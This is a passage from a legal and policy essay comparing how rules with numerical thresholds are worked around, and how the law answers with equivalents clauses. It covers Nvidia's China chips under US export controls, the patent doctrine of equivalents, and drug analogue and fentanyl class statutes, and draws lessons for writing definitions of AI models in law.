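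If a chip's maker had not "designed or marketed" it for data centres, the rule covered it only if its TPP was 4,800 or more. Nvidia's leading graphics card for gamers, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,285. In December 2023 Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 D for China, which scored about 4,707, or 11% less. The "designed or marketed" condition is a test of purpose, like the one in California's definition of a foundation model.

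### Memory bandwidth and the H20

Neither formula measured how quickly a chip can read its memory. The H20 had 96 gigabytes of fast memory that it could read at 4 terabytes a second, against 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100. Its link to other chips also ran at the same 900 gigabytes a second as the H100's, since BIS no longer counted link speed.

Memory speed matters most when a model is answering, because the chip has to read through the model's weights for each token the model writes. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, which limits it to about 3,350 ÷ 70 = 48 tokens a second for a single user, while an H20 reads 4,000 and could reach 57. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2023 that the H20 would beat the H100 by more than 20% at this kind of work, close to the gap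 calculated here. The advantage shrinks when a service handles many users at once or reads long documents, because processing speed then matters more.

This strength became more important after BIS wrote the rule, because reasoning models and reinforcement learning both depend on generating a great deal of text. The H20 was poor for pretraining but good for both of these.

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), published that December, controlled stacks of high-bandwidth memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. But it exempted memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still sell the H20. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5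 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use.

The letter covered a named product and any equal to it, much as a patent court might extend a patent's coverage under the doctrine of equivalents. It also led to another redesign. Press reports in August 2025 described a chip for China, the RTX 6000D, with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes a second, just below the reported threshold of 1,400.

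### How long each round took

| Control | Chip that fitted under it | From control to chip | From chip to tighter control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of October 7, 2022 | A800, public November 7, 2022 | 1 month | 11 months |
| Rule of October 7, 2022 | H800, public March 2023 | 5½ months | 7 months |
| Rule of October 17, 2023 | H20, first reported November 9, 2023 | 3 weeks | 17 months |
| Letter of April 9, 2025 | RTX 6000D, figures reported August 2025 | 4 months | None: BIS eased its policy 5 months later |

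The table dates each chip from when it became public, though sales could start later. Chinese companies began ordering H20s only in early 2024. For the government's response, the table counts the time until the release of the 2023 rule. The rule took general effect on November 17, 2023, but the government told Nvidia on October 23 that the requirements already applied to its main data-centre chips.

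Each time, Nvidia adapted its chips faster than BIS revised its rules. This was partly because Nvidia only had to adjust a product it knew well, while BIS had to find out what the new chip could do, agree on a measure and avoid restricting ordinary electronics. When BIS published the 2023 rule, it answered 43 public comments on the 2022 rule, covering 78 topics. It had put the 2022 rule into force within two weeks, and later explained that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

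### The rules in late 2026

After a 2025 summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has the H100's processing performance and more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. Officials now review applications to export a chip to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

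BIS set the limits so that existing chips would qualify, and gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 qualified because the government raised the limits above it, not because Nvidia redesigned the chip to fit. The change followed what Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes as months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

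The 2026 rule is also the hardest of the series to design for. According to its summary, it admits only chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published it. Under the regulation itself, the total processing performance of a given chip that an exporter sends to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its quota would be zero and another H20 could not qualify. The definitions are also tighter. Any traffic between a chip and memory that does not count as interconnect bandwidth must count as memory bandwidth, so a designer can't keep it out of both measures.

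Few chips have moved under this policy. Licences granted from December 2025 to May 2026 covered more than 879,000 chips, EconoTimes (2026) reports, but the entries were marked as approved, not shipped. China's own import licences held up deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, when Chinese-made chips had already taken most of the market. Reuters reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

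Chinese companies could also use American chips without any redesign by renting them in other countries. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a licence to buy covered chips even for a site abroad, as BIS (2026) restated in guidance on May 31. Renting the chips did not require a licence. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing time over a network is not an export. The controls set numerical limits for chips, but whether they applied still depended on the definition of "export".

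BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that covered chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s come to 32 million TPP, so renting a similar cluster abroad would be well over the threshold. The rule adds together data centres that operate as a linked whole, which stops operators from splitting a large cluster on paper. Morrison Foerster already advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest.

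### Evasion, or a threshold doing its job

Gina Raimondo, who was Commerce Secretary when BIS wrote the 2022 and 2023 rules, took both sides of this argument in December 2023. On December 2, she warned chip companies at a defence forum that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off so that China could do AI with it, "I'm going to control it the very next day." On December 11, she told Reuters that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China", except for the most powerful ones.

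The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Any threshold leaves some products legal to sell, and a maker switching to a weaker product is the intended result. It is evasion only if the new product keeps the ability the rule was meant to withhold. This test gives different results for different rounds of the controls.

The charge of evasion fits the A800 and H800 best. They lost no processing performance, and good engineers could make up for much of the bandwidth they lost. BIS's finding that chips outside the controls were nearly as good for training supports this, as does its decision to rewrite the definition. Nvidia can fairly reply that it followed a published test exactly, but that does little to defend the test.

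BIS wrote its 2023 formulas to limit training, and they did limit the H20's usefulness for pretraining. A buyer would need almost seven H20s to match one H100's processing, and about 13,700 to match DeepSeek's cluster, along with the power, space and links to run them. The H20's strength at inference is harder to classify as a workaround. Nvidia gave it faster memory than the H100, which looks like a deliberate use of something the rule did not measure. But that memory became more valuable later, as reasoning models spread, and BIS could not easily have written the 2023 rule around it. The rule therefore failed mostly because AI changed after it was written. Raimondo's promise to act the next day would have fixed this, but in practice action took 17 months and a change of government.

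The RTX 6000D has about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth, making it a weaker chip, and press reports of thin demand in China suggest that buyers thought so too. The RTX 4090 D was almost as powerful as the RTX 4090, though a gaming card matters less. Renting H100s abroad supports the charge of evasion as well as the H800 does, because the customer got the full chip.

### Why chips are the easy case

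Chips suit numerical rules much better than AI models do. Only a few companies design powerful chips, so the government could control the H20 with a letter to Nvidia. Laws on models have to reach many developers, some of whom publish their work for anyone to use.

A chip is also easy to measure. BIS assumes the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its brochure, and a manufacturer that wants customers has little reason to understate it. Under the 2026 policy, an independent American laboratory must also check a sample from every shipment to China. A model developer has no comparable reason to advertise its training compute.

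A buyer can't raise a chip's total processing performance after it leaves the factory, but a model's abilities can grow after release through fine-tuning or a better scaffold. A late export rule can also still stop chips that have not shipped. BIS's 2023 rule ended legal sales of new H800s to China, although it could not recall those already there, including those DeepSeek used to train V3 a year later. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, so a definition revised 11 or 17 months later would be too late to keep the model from anyone who wanted it.

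## The doctrine of equivalents: reaching beyond a claim's words

The US government's April 2025 letter about Nvidia's H20 chip also covered any other chip that matched it on certain measures. American judges have been able to extend patent claims in a similar way since 1853. Under the doctrine of equivalents, a product that lacks an element of a claim still infringes if it has a close enough substitute. If judges read AI statutes this way, a narrow definition would do less harm, because a court could extend it to a system that a developer had changed only slightly. However, patent owners who rely on the doctrine usually lose.

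### Why judges went beyond the words

The doctrine began with *Winans v. Denmead*, a Supreme Court case about railway coal cars. Ross Winans had patented a car with a cone-shaped body, and a competitor named Denmead built one with eight flat sides that carried coal about as well. The Court sided with Winans by one vote. The majority thought a patent would be worth little if anyone could copy the invention in a different shape. The four dissenters answered that the law required inventors to specify what they claimed, and they predicted "oppressive and costly litigation" (Lim, 2020, *Judging Equivalents*).

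Lim draws on the law professors Michael Meurer and Craig Nard to explain why claims end up too narrow. The drafter may make a mistake, have no exact words for a new thing, or be unable to foresee how technology will develop. People who write statutes have the same difficulties.

The modern form of the doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Graver Tank & Mfg. Co. v. Linde Air Products Co.* (1950), a dispute over welding flux, which melts over a joint and protects the hot metal. Linde's patent claimed a flux that combined calcium fluoride with the silicate of an alkaline earth metal, such as magnesium. Linde's own product, Unionmelt, used magnesium silicate. According to Quimbee's *Graver Tank v. Linde Air Products Co*, the competing product, Lincolnweld 660, was identical except that it used manganese silicate. Manganese is not an alkaline earth metal, so Lincolnweld was outside the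 claim's literal scope.

The Court upheld a finding of infringement anyway. The two fluxes worked in practically the same way with the same result, and specialists already knew that manganese silicate could be used in welding flux. Justice Jackson wrote that if a copyist could avoid infringement by changing an unimportant detail, a patent would be "a hollow and useless thing". The defendants had also presented no evidence of independent research, so the trial judge could infer that they had imitated Linde's product. In dissent, Justice Black compared a claim under this doctrine to "a nose of wax" that an owner could twist in any direction. He pointed out that Congress already let owners whose claims were too narrow ask the Patent Office to reissue the patent.

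### How a court compares one element with another

Judges use two tests for equivalence. Under the function-way-result test, a substitute is equivalent if its function, the way it works and the result it produces are all close to those of the claimed element. Under the insubstantial-differences test, the court considers whether the difference between the substitute and the claimed element matters. In 1997 a unanimous Supreme Court declined to choose between the tests. Justice Thomas, who wrote the opinion, noted that the function-way-result test suits machines better than other inventions, and that the insubstantial-differences test gives little guidance about which differences are insubstantial.

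Under either test, the court compares individual elements, as the all-elements rule requires. Rivals usually sell products that do the same job, so the function and the result tend to match, and the parties mostly disagree about the way. Judge Lourie of the Federal Circuit pointed out that if a court describes the "way" too generally, ibuprofen could infringe a claim to aspirin, because both relieve pain by a similar route despite their different chemical structures.

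The hybrid models discussed earlier, which replace attention layers with state-space layers, show how the test would apply to AI. Both kinds of layer let a network use earlier words when it processes the current one, with similar results but through different calculations. An engineer for the regulator would say that both pass information forward through the text, and an engineer for the developer would say that the two calculations have little in common. Both would be right, so the result would depend on how specifically the judge described the "way" each layer works. In the Selden case, Judge Noyes chose a detailed description, and the carmakers won because their fuel exploded instead of burning slowly.

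### A process run outside the claimed range

The closest parallel to a compute threshold comes from the U.S. Supreme Court case *Warner-Jenkinson Company, Inc. v. Hilton Davis Chemical Co.* (1997). Hilton Davis had patented a way of purifying dye by forcing it through a membrane with very fine pores. The claim required a pressure of about 200 to 400 pounds per square inch and a pH "from approximately 6.0 to 9.0". In 1986 Warner-Jenkinson developed a similar process that ran at pH 5.0 and pressures of 200 to nearly 500 pounds per square inch. The company learned of the patent only after it began using the process commercially.

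pH is a logarithmic scale, so a liquid at pH 5 has ten times the concentration of hydrogen ions of a liquid at pH 6. Powers of ten work the same way, and a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is one step, or a factor of ten, below a threshold of 10²⁶. Neither gap shows by itself whether the product outside the range works as well as one inside it. Hilton Davis said it had tested its process successfully down to pH 2.2, which would mean that the lower limit made no practical difference. Warner-Jenkinson said the inventors had set the limit because the process foamed below pH 6 and nobody had shown that it worked there.

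Hilton Davis conceded that Warner-Jenkinson did not literally infringe and relied only on the doctrine of equivalents. A jury found that Warner-Jenkinson had infringed, though unintentionally, and awarded a fifth of the damages Hilton Davis had asked for. The trial judge then barred Warner-Jenkinson from using the process below pH 9.01 and 500 pounds of pressure. The order set no lower pH limit, so the claim's lower limit of 6.0 no longer restricted anything. The Federal Circuit affirmed, with five of its twelve judges dissenting.

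The U.S. Supreme Court kept the doctrine and sent the case back. Thomas wrote that a court may not apply equivalence so broadly that it eliminates an element entirely, and that the lower court had not considered this properly. That court also had to find out why the inventors had added the lower limit.

Thomas also rejected Warner-Jenkinson's argument that courts should apply the doctrine only to copyists, holding that intent "plays no role". An equivalents rule can therefore cover unintentional drift as well as deliberate evasion, and most of the changes that take AI models outside a definition look like drift. Evidence of copying may still influence the outcome. In Lim's 316 cases, patent owners won about 60% of those in which the court discussed copying and 40% of those about designing around or independent invention, though each group had only about 25 to 30 cases.

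Thomas also held that courts judge equivalence at the time of infringement. Warner-Jenkinson wanted to cover only substitutes disclosed in the patent, and the dissenting Federal Circuit judges favoured a less strict rule covering only those known when the patent issued. Thomas rejected both rules. He reasoned that what specialists know about swapping one element for another is evidence of how similar the two are, whenever they learned it. A patent can therefore cover a substitute that did not exist when the claim was written.

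*Hughes Aircraft v. United States*, for example, concerned Donald Williams's patent on a system for turning a spinning satellite. The satellite sent readings to the ground, and the ground crew told it when to fire its jet. Later government satellites used on-board computers for some of this work. The Federal Circuit found infringement in 1983, and again in 1998 after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider the case in light of *Warner-Jenkinson*. The judges regarded the on-board computer as a later technology that did the same job.

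### What patent owners cannot recover

Judges can use four limits to stop the doctrine from making a claim's wording irrelevant. Lim (2022), in *The (Unnoticed) Revitalization of the Doctrine of Equivalents*, describes all four as protecting public notice, and most of them penalise a drafter who could have written a better claim.

**Prosecution history estoppel** prevents a patent owner from reclaiming what it gave up to get the patent. The examiner of Hilton Davis's application had objected that an earlier patent, Booth, described a similar process above pH 9. The inventors added the upper limit of 9.0 to avoid Booth, so Hilton Davis could not later argue that a process at pH 9.5 was equivalent. Nobody could explain why they had added the lower limit. Thomas put the burden of explaining an amendment on the owner, and told courts to presume that an unexplained amendment was made to get the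 patent, so that owners would not benefit from keeping poor records.

In *Festo* (2002), the Supreme Court had to decide how much an owner gives up by narrowing a claim. Festo had patented a device that moves objects with magnets. During its applications it had added elements, including a pair of sealing rings and a sleeve made of magnetisable material. SMC, its competitor, used a single two-way ring and a sleeve that could not be magnetised. The Federal Circuit had ruled in 2000 that an owner who narrows an element loses all equivalents for it. The Supreme Court replaced this with a presumption that the owner surrendered everything between the old wording and the new. The owner can rebut the presumption by showing one of three things:

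- The substitute was unforeseeable when the owner narrowed the claim.
- The reason for the amendment had only a tangential connection to the substitute. In one later case, an owner had specified a single vacuum source close to the resin it was drawing through a tube, because an earlier inventor had put the source far away. The change concerned distance, so it did not stop the owner from pursuing a rival that used several sources.
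- Some other reason, such as the limits of language, kept the owner from describing the substitute. Lim found only one case that raised this exception between 2009 and 2019.

Festo won on the principle but lost the case in 2007, when the Federal Circuit held that SMC's substitute had been foreseeable. The court treats a substitute as foreseeable if it existed at the time, even if no specialist would have known it could do the job.

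The court applied estoppel more widely in July 2025, in *Colibri v. Medtronic*, a dispute over a method of implanting replacement heart valves. Colibri had applied for one claim in which the surgeon pushes the valve out of a sheath and another in which the surgeon pulls the sheath back. It cancelled the second after the examiner objected. A jury awarded Colibri more than $100 million on the theory that Medtronic's method of pulling the sheath back was equivalent to pushing the valve out. The Federal Circuit overturned the award. Colibri had never changed the wording of the claim it sued on, but by cancelling a closely related claim it had told the public it was giving up the method Medtronic used.

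**The public dedication rule** prevents a patent owner from using the doctrine of equivalents to cover what the patent describes but does not claim. In *Johnson & Johnston v. R.E. Service* (2002), the patent claimed a sheet of aluminium that protects fragile copper foil while circuit boards are made. Its description said other metals, such as stainless steel, would also work. A rival used steel, and the Federal Circuit held that the owner had given steel to the public by mentioning it without claiming it. Otherwise an applicant could get a narrow claim past the examiner and enforce a broad one in court. Linde's patent in *Graver Tank* had also mentioned the substitute used there, manganese silicate, but the judges distinguished that case because Linde had claimed it, in broader claims that the courts had struck down.

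Judges disagree about how to apply **the bar on reading an element out of a claim**, which the Hilton Davis injunction seemed to break. Some have refused to treat the opposite of a claimed feature as its equivalent. Bloomberg Government's *Doctrine of Equivalents Is Strong Patentee Tool, but Needs Care* (2026), written by two patent litigators, reports that the federal court in Delaware accepted such an argument in 2023 and rejected one in March 2025. Judge William Bryson thinks a court should apply the bar only when no reasonable juror could find the two elements equivalent. The disagreement matters for numerical limits because every figure below a minimum is in a sense the opposite of what the text requires. If opposites could never be equivalent, even a pH of 5.9 could not count as equivalent to the claimed minimum.

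**The bar on covering prior art**, meaning what others had already done, stops a patent owner from winning coverage in court that the Patent Office would have refused. The judge imagines a claim just wide enough to cover the rival's product literally, then asks whether the Patent Office should have granted it. An imaginary claim covering pH 6 to 9.5 would have failed because Booth already worked above pH 9.

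These limits remove most of the substitutes that an inventor could have thought of, so what remains is mostly technology that came later. In *Equivalency and Patent Law's Possession Paradox*, Holbrook (2009) finds it odd that inventors now get more protection for things they could not have made than for things they could have. He suggests covering a later device only if someone skilled in the field could have built it from the patent's description by the time of the infringement. That test is too demanding for an AI statute, which does not teach anyone how to build a model, but legislators face the same question of what connects a new system to an old definition whose words do not cover it.

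### How often patent owners win

The standard figures come from *The (unnoticed) demise of the doctrine of equivalents* (2007), by Allison and the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley. They collected every reported decision on the doctrine from three eighteen-month periods, before, during and after the Federal Circuit's absolute bar on equivalents for amended claim elements. Lim's two studies cover the following decade.

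| Study | Cases | Years | Patent owner won anything | Patent owner won on the merits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allison and Lemley | 413 | 1999–2005, in three periods | 24% | Under 10% |
| Lim, published 2020 | 316 | 2009–2018 | 32.6% | Not compared here |
| Lim, published 2022 | 351 | 2009–2019 | Not compared here | About 20% |

In the earliest study, more than two-thirds of the wins were only refusals to end the case before trial. For comparison, Lim reports that patent owners in general won 58% of the time.

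*Festo* made little difference, although it had alarmed patent lawyers and Allison and Lemley had expected it to matter. Patent owners won 27.6% of cases before the absolute bar, 21.7% while it was in force and 22.2% after the Supreme Court lifted it. Allison and Lemley concluded that the doctrine was nearly dead by the late 1990s, and attributed this to a 1996 Supreme Court decision that made judges responsible for interpreting claims. Judges began to do this before trial, and once they had decided that a product was outside the words of a claim, they were reluctant to let a jury decide whether it was close enough. A separate set of cases from 1993 to 1995, in which the doctrine was still healthy, fits that explanation.

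Lim argues that the doctrine has revived, because the success rate on the merits has doubled, but the number of successes probably has not doubled. Allison and Lemley found about 92 cases a year and a success rate below 10%, which is at most nine wins a year. Lim found about 32 cases a year and a success rate of about a fifth, which is about six wins. The comparison is rough because the studies gathered their cases differently, but it fits Lim's suggestion, made about one type of claim, that patent owners now choose stronger cases. In 2019 the Federal Circuit wrote that the doctrine applies "only in exceptional cases", then deleted the phrase.

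About half the cases in Lim's earlier study did not mention any of the four limits, so many patent owners must have lost for simpler reasons. The Federal Circuit's 2025 rulings give some idea of those reasons. The court requires detailed testimony linking each substitute to a particular element, and Bloomberg Government reports that Labcorp's evidence against Qiagen fell short. In a November case between Smartrend and Opti-Luxx, the owner's expert contradicted the patent's account of an element's purpose. In December the court rejected Wonderland's case against Evenflo because Wonderland argued about the "overall mechanism" rather than the individual elements.

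Judges have also worried that juries would be too generous to inventors. Lim found no visible difference between jury trials and trials before a judge, and defendants did better in both.

### Britain and Germany

Until *Actavis v Eli Lilly* on 12 July 2017, British judges refused to recognise a separate doctrine of equivalents. They interpreted claims according to their purpose, which sometimes led to a similar result. The case digest lists *Actavis* among the later decisions that cite the American case *Graver Tank and Manufacturing Co Inc v Linde Air Products Co*.

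Lilly had patented the use of pemetrexed disodium, a cancer drug, together with vitamin B12. Actavis planned to sell pemetrexed in three forms other than the disodium salt, all with the same tumour-attacking part. The UK Supreme Court held that all three would infringe, and gave judges three questions to ask in future cases. Does the variant achieve substantially the same result as the invention in substantially the same way? Would a skilled reader who knew that it achieved the result find it obvious that it did so in the same way? Would that reader still have concluded that the patent owner meant the claim's words to be applied strictly?

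Germany's Federal Court of Justice asks similar questions, which it set out in a group of rulings in 2002. The variant must have the same effect, a skilled reader must have been able to find it, and the reader's reasoning must start from the claim itself. Several of those rulings concerned claims containing figures, and the court said a skilled reader will normally take a figure as a real limit because numbers are usually more definite than words. In 2011 it adopted something close to the American dedication rule for patents that describe several options but claim only one.

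Judges in all three countries have considered pemetrexed, and the American and German rules did not reliably protect the rival products either. In 2016 the German court overturned a ruling that another salt did not infringe. In 2019 the Federal Circuit found infringement by equivalents, although Lilly had narrowed its American claim from a whole class of drugs to pemetrexed disodium. Lilly had narrowed the claim to avoid earlier work on other drugs in the class, and the choice of salt was tangential to that purpose. A company deciding whether to launch a rival product would have expected more protection from the American limits than the court gave. The UK court would consult the application record only in limited circumstances.

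### Fair protection against clear notice

The patent scholar Donald Chisum called the central dispute the "fair protection-certainty conundrum". If courts read claims strictly, rivals can take an invention by changing a detail, but if courts read them loosely, nobody can be sure what a claim covers, and a cautious competitor gives up lawful products. Paul Michel, a former chief judge of the Federal Circuit who had to apply the doctrine, called it the least predictable in patent law.

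Critics also doubt that inventors need the doctrine. Lee Petherbridge, a law professor whose work Lim summarises, noted that inventors filed patent applications at an increasing rate while courts were cutting it back. But inventors could have been filing more to make up for the protection they had lost.

The dispute is over who should bear the loss when the text of a patent claim leaves a gap. The Federal Circuit has usually placed it on the patent owner, who had the chance to write a broader claim when the public did not. That reasoning is persuasive for patents but works less well for a law on dangerous AI, where the legislature writes the definition and the public bears the danger if it is too narrow. The developer still has a strong case for clear notice of what the law covers, particularly if the penalties are criminal, but the legislature's poor drafting did not harm it.

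### Could judges repair a narrow AI definition?

Suppose a California judge applied the doctrine to SB 53, and a developer had trained a very capable model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, 10% below the statute's threshold. The state could argue that the difference is insubstantial, and *Warner-Jenkinson* suggests that a numerical limit does not rule out that argument. The judge would then have to consider why the legislature set the threshold. It conceded in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier may need further legislation. A patent judge would probably treat those models as subject matter that the drafter had described and chosen not to claim.

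New York's law would be even harder to extend to distilled models, because lawmakers deleted the clause that covered them. Colibri lost its verdict because it had cancelled a claim in much the same way. Prosecution history estoppel does not apply to statutes, but judges often treat a deleted clause as evidence that lawmakers did not want the law to cover what the clause covered.

An equivalents argument is strongest when it concerns technology that nobody foresaw, and AI lawmakers could not easily claim that. They knew that training was becoming more efficient, and California requires yearly recommendations on whether its definitions need updating. By the standard that defeated Festo, almost every way to stay below a compute threshold was foreseeable when the legislature set it.

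Litigation is also slow. Warner-Jenkinson began using its process in 1986, Hilton Davis sued in 1991, and equivalence was still undecided in 1997. By the time a court had ruled on an AI model, developers would have replaced it many times.

Outside patent law, judges may not go beyond a law's wording at all. The Ninth Circuit recognized that its reading of the Audio Home Recording Act would let manufacturers avoid the law, but it still followed the text. Instead of relying on judges, the EU AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. Developers can read that provision before they start training.

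## Statutes that cover close substitutes: drug analogues and catch-all clauses

A judge who refuses to stretch a statute will still apply one that expressly covers close substitutes. Legislatures can therefore write their own doctrine of equivalents, as the US Congress did for drugs in 1986. Prosecutors have had forty years to use that law, and drug makers to respond to it.

### Why Congress went beyond a list of names

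The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five lists, called schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, holds drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025), the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) must weigh eight factors before it lists a drug permanently. Someone who slightly alters a listed drug gets an unlisted substance and can sell it until the DEA lists it too.

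Congress first tried to speed up listing in 1984, when it allowed temporary listings after a shorter review. Under the current rules, these last up to two years, with a possible third. In 1985 the Senate Judiciary Committee still described police as one step behind underground chemists. The problem persisted. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, cites DEA officials as saying that a temporary listing for a new relative of fentanyl typically took more than a year. More new relatives appeared in the meantime.

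The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 let prosecutors charge people over drugs that nobody had listed. If the seller means people to consume a "controlled substance analogue", courts treat it as a Schedule I drug. The definition has three clauses:

- its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II;
- its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug;
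- the seller claims or intends that it has such an effect.

Like the function-way-result test in patent law, the definition depends on both what a substitute does and how it does it. But Congress left unclear how the clauses fit together. The House bill had an "and" after the first clause, and the final Act dropped it. Prosecutors argued that any one clause was enough. In *United States v. Forbes* (D. Colo. 1992), Judge Babcock rejected that reading because it would make alcohol and caffeine analogues, and even powdered sugar if somebody sold it as cocaine. He required a similar structure together with either a similar effect or a claim of one. A later appeals court opinion lists the Third and Eighth Circuits among the courts that read the Act the same way.

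That reading excludes coffee, but it also gives sellers a way around the Act, because a drug that works just like heroin is not an analogue if its structure is different enough.

### Vagueness, and the case against Forbes

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids criminal laws so vague that ordinary people have to guess what they prohibit. Judges object that such laws punish people who had no fair warning and let police, prosecutors and juries make policy case by case. Under the related rule of lenity, a court resolves serious doubt about what a criminal statute means in the defendant's favour.

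The defendants in *Forbes* had allegedly sold AET, which the drug company Upjohn had introduced as an antidepressant in 1960 and withdrawn several years later because of side effects. Anyone could still buy it by mail from chemical suppliers. The government said AET was substantially similar to two Schedule I hallucinogens.

Two university pharmacologists and one of the DEA's own chemists thought that AET was not similar to the other two drugs. A second DEA chemist thought it was, because all three shared a common core, while the first had compared a different part of the molecule. The second chemist also conceded that reputable scientists disagreed about how to judge similarity. An earlier prosecutor had declined to charge Forbes over AET because of this disagreement, and Forbes had obtained the DEA's paperwork showing it.

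Babcock dismissed the case before trial, finding that nobody could have worked out beforehand whether AET was covered. He reasoned partly that Upjohn had not designed AET to imitate an illegal drug. He also read the Act as not requiring prosecutors to show that a defendant knew of the similarity, which would have left guilt to a "battle of the experts".

Most courts have rejected vagueness challenges like the one in *Forbes*. The Fifth Circuit had already upheld the Act in 1989 and 1990, and an appeals court opinion on Justia rejected a vagueness argument built on *Forbes*. These rulings conflict with *Forbes* less than they seem to, because outside free-speech cases judges test vagueness against the facts before them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia explained in *United States v. Klecker* (2002) that a person whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot complain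 that it is unclear for somebody else. *Forbes* therefore showed only that the phrase "substantially similar" can fail when the government's own experts disagree and the field has no agreed method of comparison. Defendants still make the vagueness argument, and the *Galecki Cert. Petition* (2024) presented it to the Supreme Court in a case about a newer drug.

Engineers have no settled method for deciding whether two AI models are similar, and a regulator's experts could easily disagree about a hybrid model, as the DEA's chemists did about AET.

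### What a seller has to know

In 2011, police in Charlottesville, Virginia, investigated a video store that sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine or methamphetamine. The supplier, Stephen McFadden, had compared the products to cocaine and crystal meth. He had also labeled many of them with words from the Act, such as "not for human consumption", or with statements that they contained no listed drug or analogue.

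A jury convicted McFadden after the trial judge told it that prosecutors had to prove only that McFadden knowingly sold something with a similar effect and meant people to consume it. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), reproduced by FindLaw, the Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, and they can do so in two ways:

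- by showing that the defendant knew the law controlled it, even without knowing what it was;
- by showing that the defendant knew the features that make it an analogue, even without having heard of the Act.

Justice Thomas wrote both this opinion and *Warner-Jenkinson*, which held that intent plays no role in patent equivalence, so the two decisions show how much more a criminal law needs. He added that a knowledge requirement eases worries about vagueness, which partly answers Babcock's complaint. Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a drug's identity should be enough. As an example, he named two cough suppressants that people also take recreationally and asked which one was controlled.

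A developer always knows how it built a model but learns what the model can do only by testing it. If the law punished only developers who knew that their model matched a dangerous one, a developer could avoid liability by not testing. McFadden's lawyers had proposed a jury instruction that would also have covered a seller who "deliberately avoided knowledge". An AI statute would need that rule or, better, a duty to test.

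The government won most of the constitutional arguments but still found the Act hard to use. A conviction over one substance doesn't bind the next jury, which has to weigh the chemistry again, so sellers and prosecutors never get a reliable list of which substances count as similar. The Congressional Research Service reports that the results are inconsistent and the cases expensive.

### Banning a whole class

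In February 2018 the DEA placed fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I as a class instead of listing them one by one. The order covered any unlisted substance related to fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of structural change. Congress extended the order ten times and made it permanent in July 2025. The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) lets the Attorney General publish a list of covered substances, but a substance that fits the definition is illegal even if it is not on the list.

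A class rule gives clearer notice than the "substantially similar" test, since a chemist can check a molecule against the five changes, and prosecutors no longer have to prove a similar effect. But the class contains thousands of substances whose effects nobody has studied. GAO notes that small changes to an opioid can make it far stronger or completely inactive, and that naloxone, the drug that reverses heroin overdoses, chemically resembles heroin. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) reports that some critics consider the class both too broad, because it may cover inactive substances, and too narrow, because it leaves out dangerous opioids unrelated to fentanyl. The 2025 Act has no fast procedure for releasing a substance that proves harmless.

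Law enforcement officials told GAO that the class rule had removed the reason to invent new variants. Reports of these substances did drop, but most of the drop comes from a change in what was counted. Laboratories reported 7,058 police encounters with individually unlisted fentanyl relatives in 2016 and 2017, and 787 in 2018 and 2019, a fall of 89%. The DEA had listed 11 of these substances by name shortly before the class order, which took them out of the later count. Adding back their 5,065 reports brings the later total to 5,852, a fall of about 17%.

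The number of new variants is better evidence. The DEA identified 26 in the 25 months before the order and 12 in the 30 months after it, so the monthly rate fell by more than half. GAO did not try to establish the cause, and China's own class ban, introduced in May 2019, may have contributed. By late 2020, US prosecutors had used the class provision in only eight cases, so any effect the order had came mainly from deterrence.

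### What appeared in place of the banned class

Makers who stopped varying fentanyl could turn to opioids outside the class. Nitazenes, which drug researchers first made in the 1950s, are a separate family of opioids that can be at least as strong as fentanyl. Zhu, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2026) counted 43 laboratory reports of nitazenes in the United States in 2019 and 1,905 in 2024, with most of the growth before 2021. One nitazene accounted for almost 98% of the reports in 2019, but by 2024 two others each made up about 30%.

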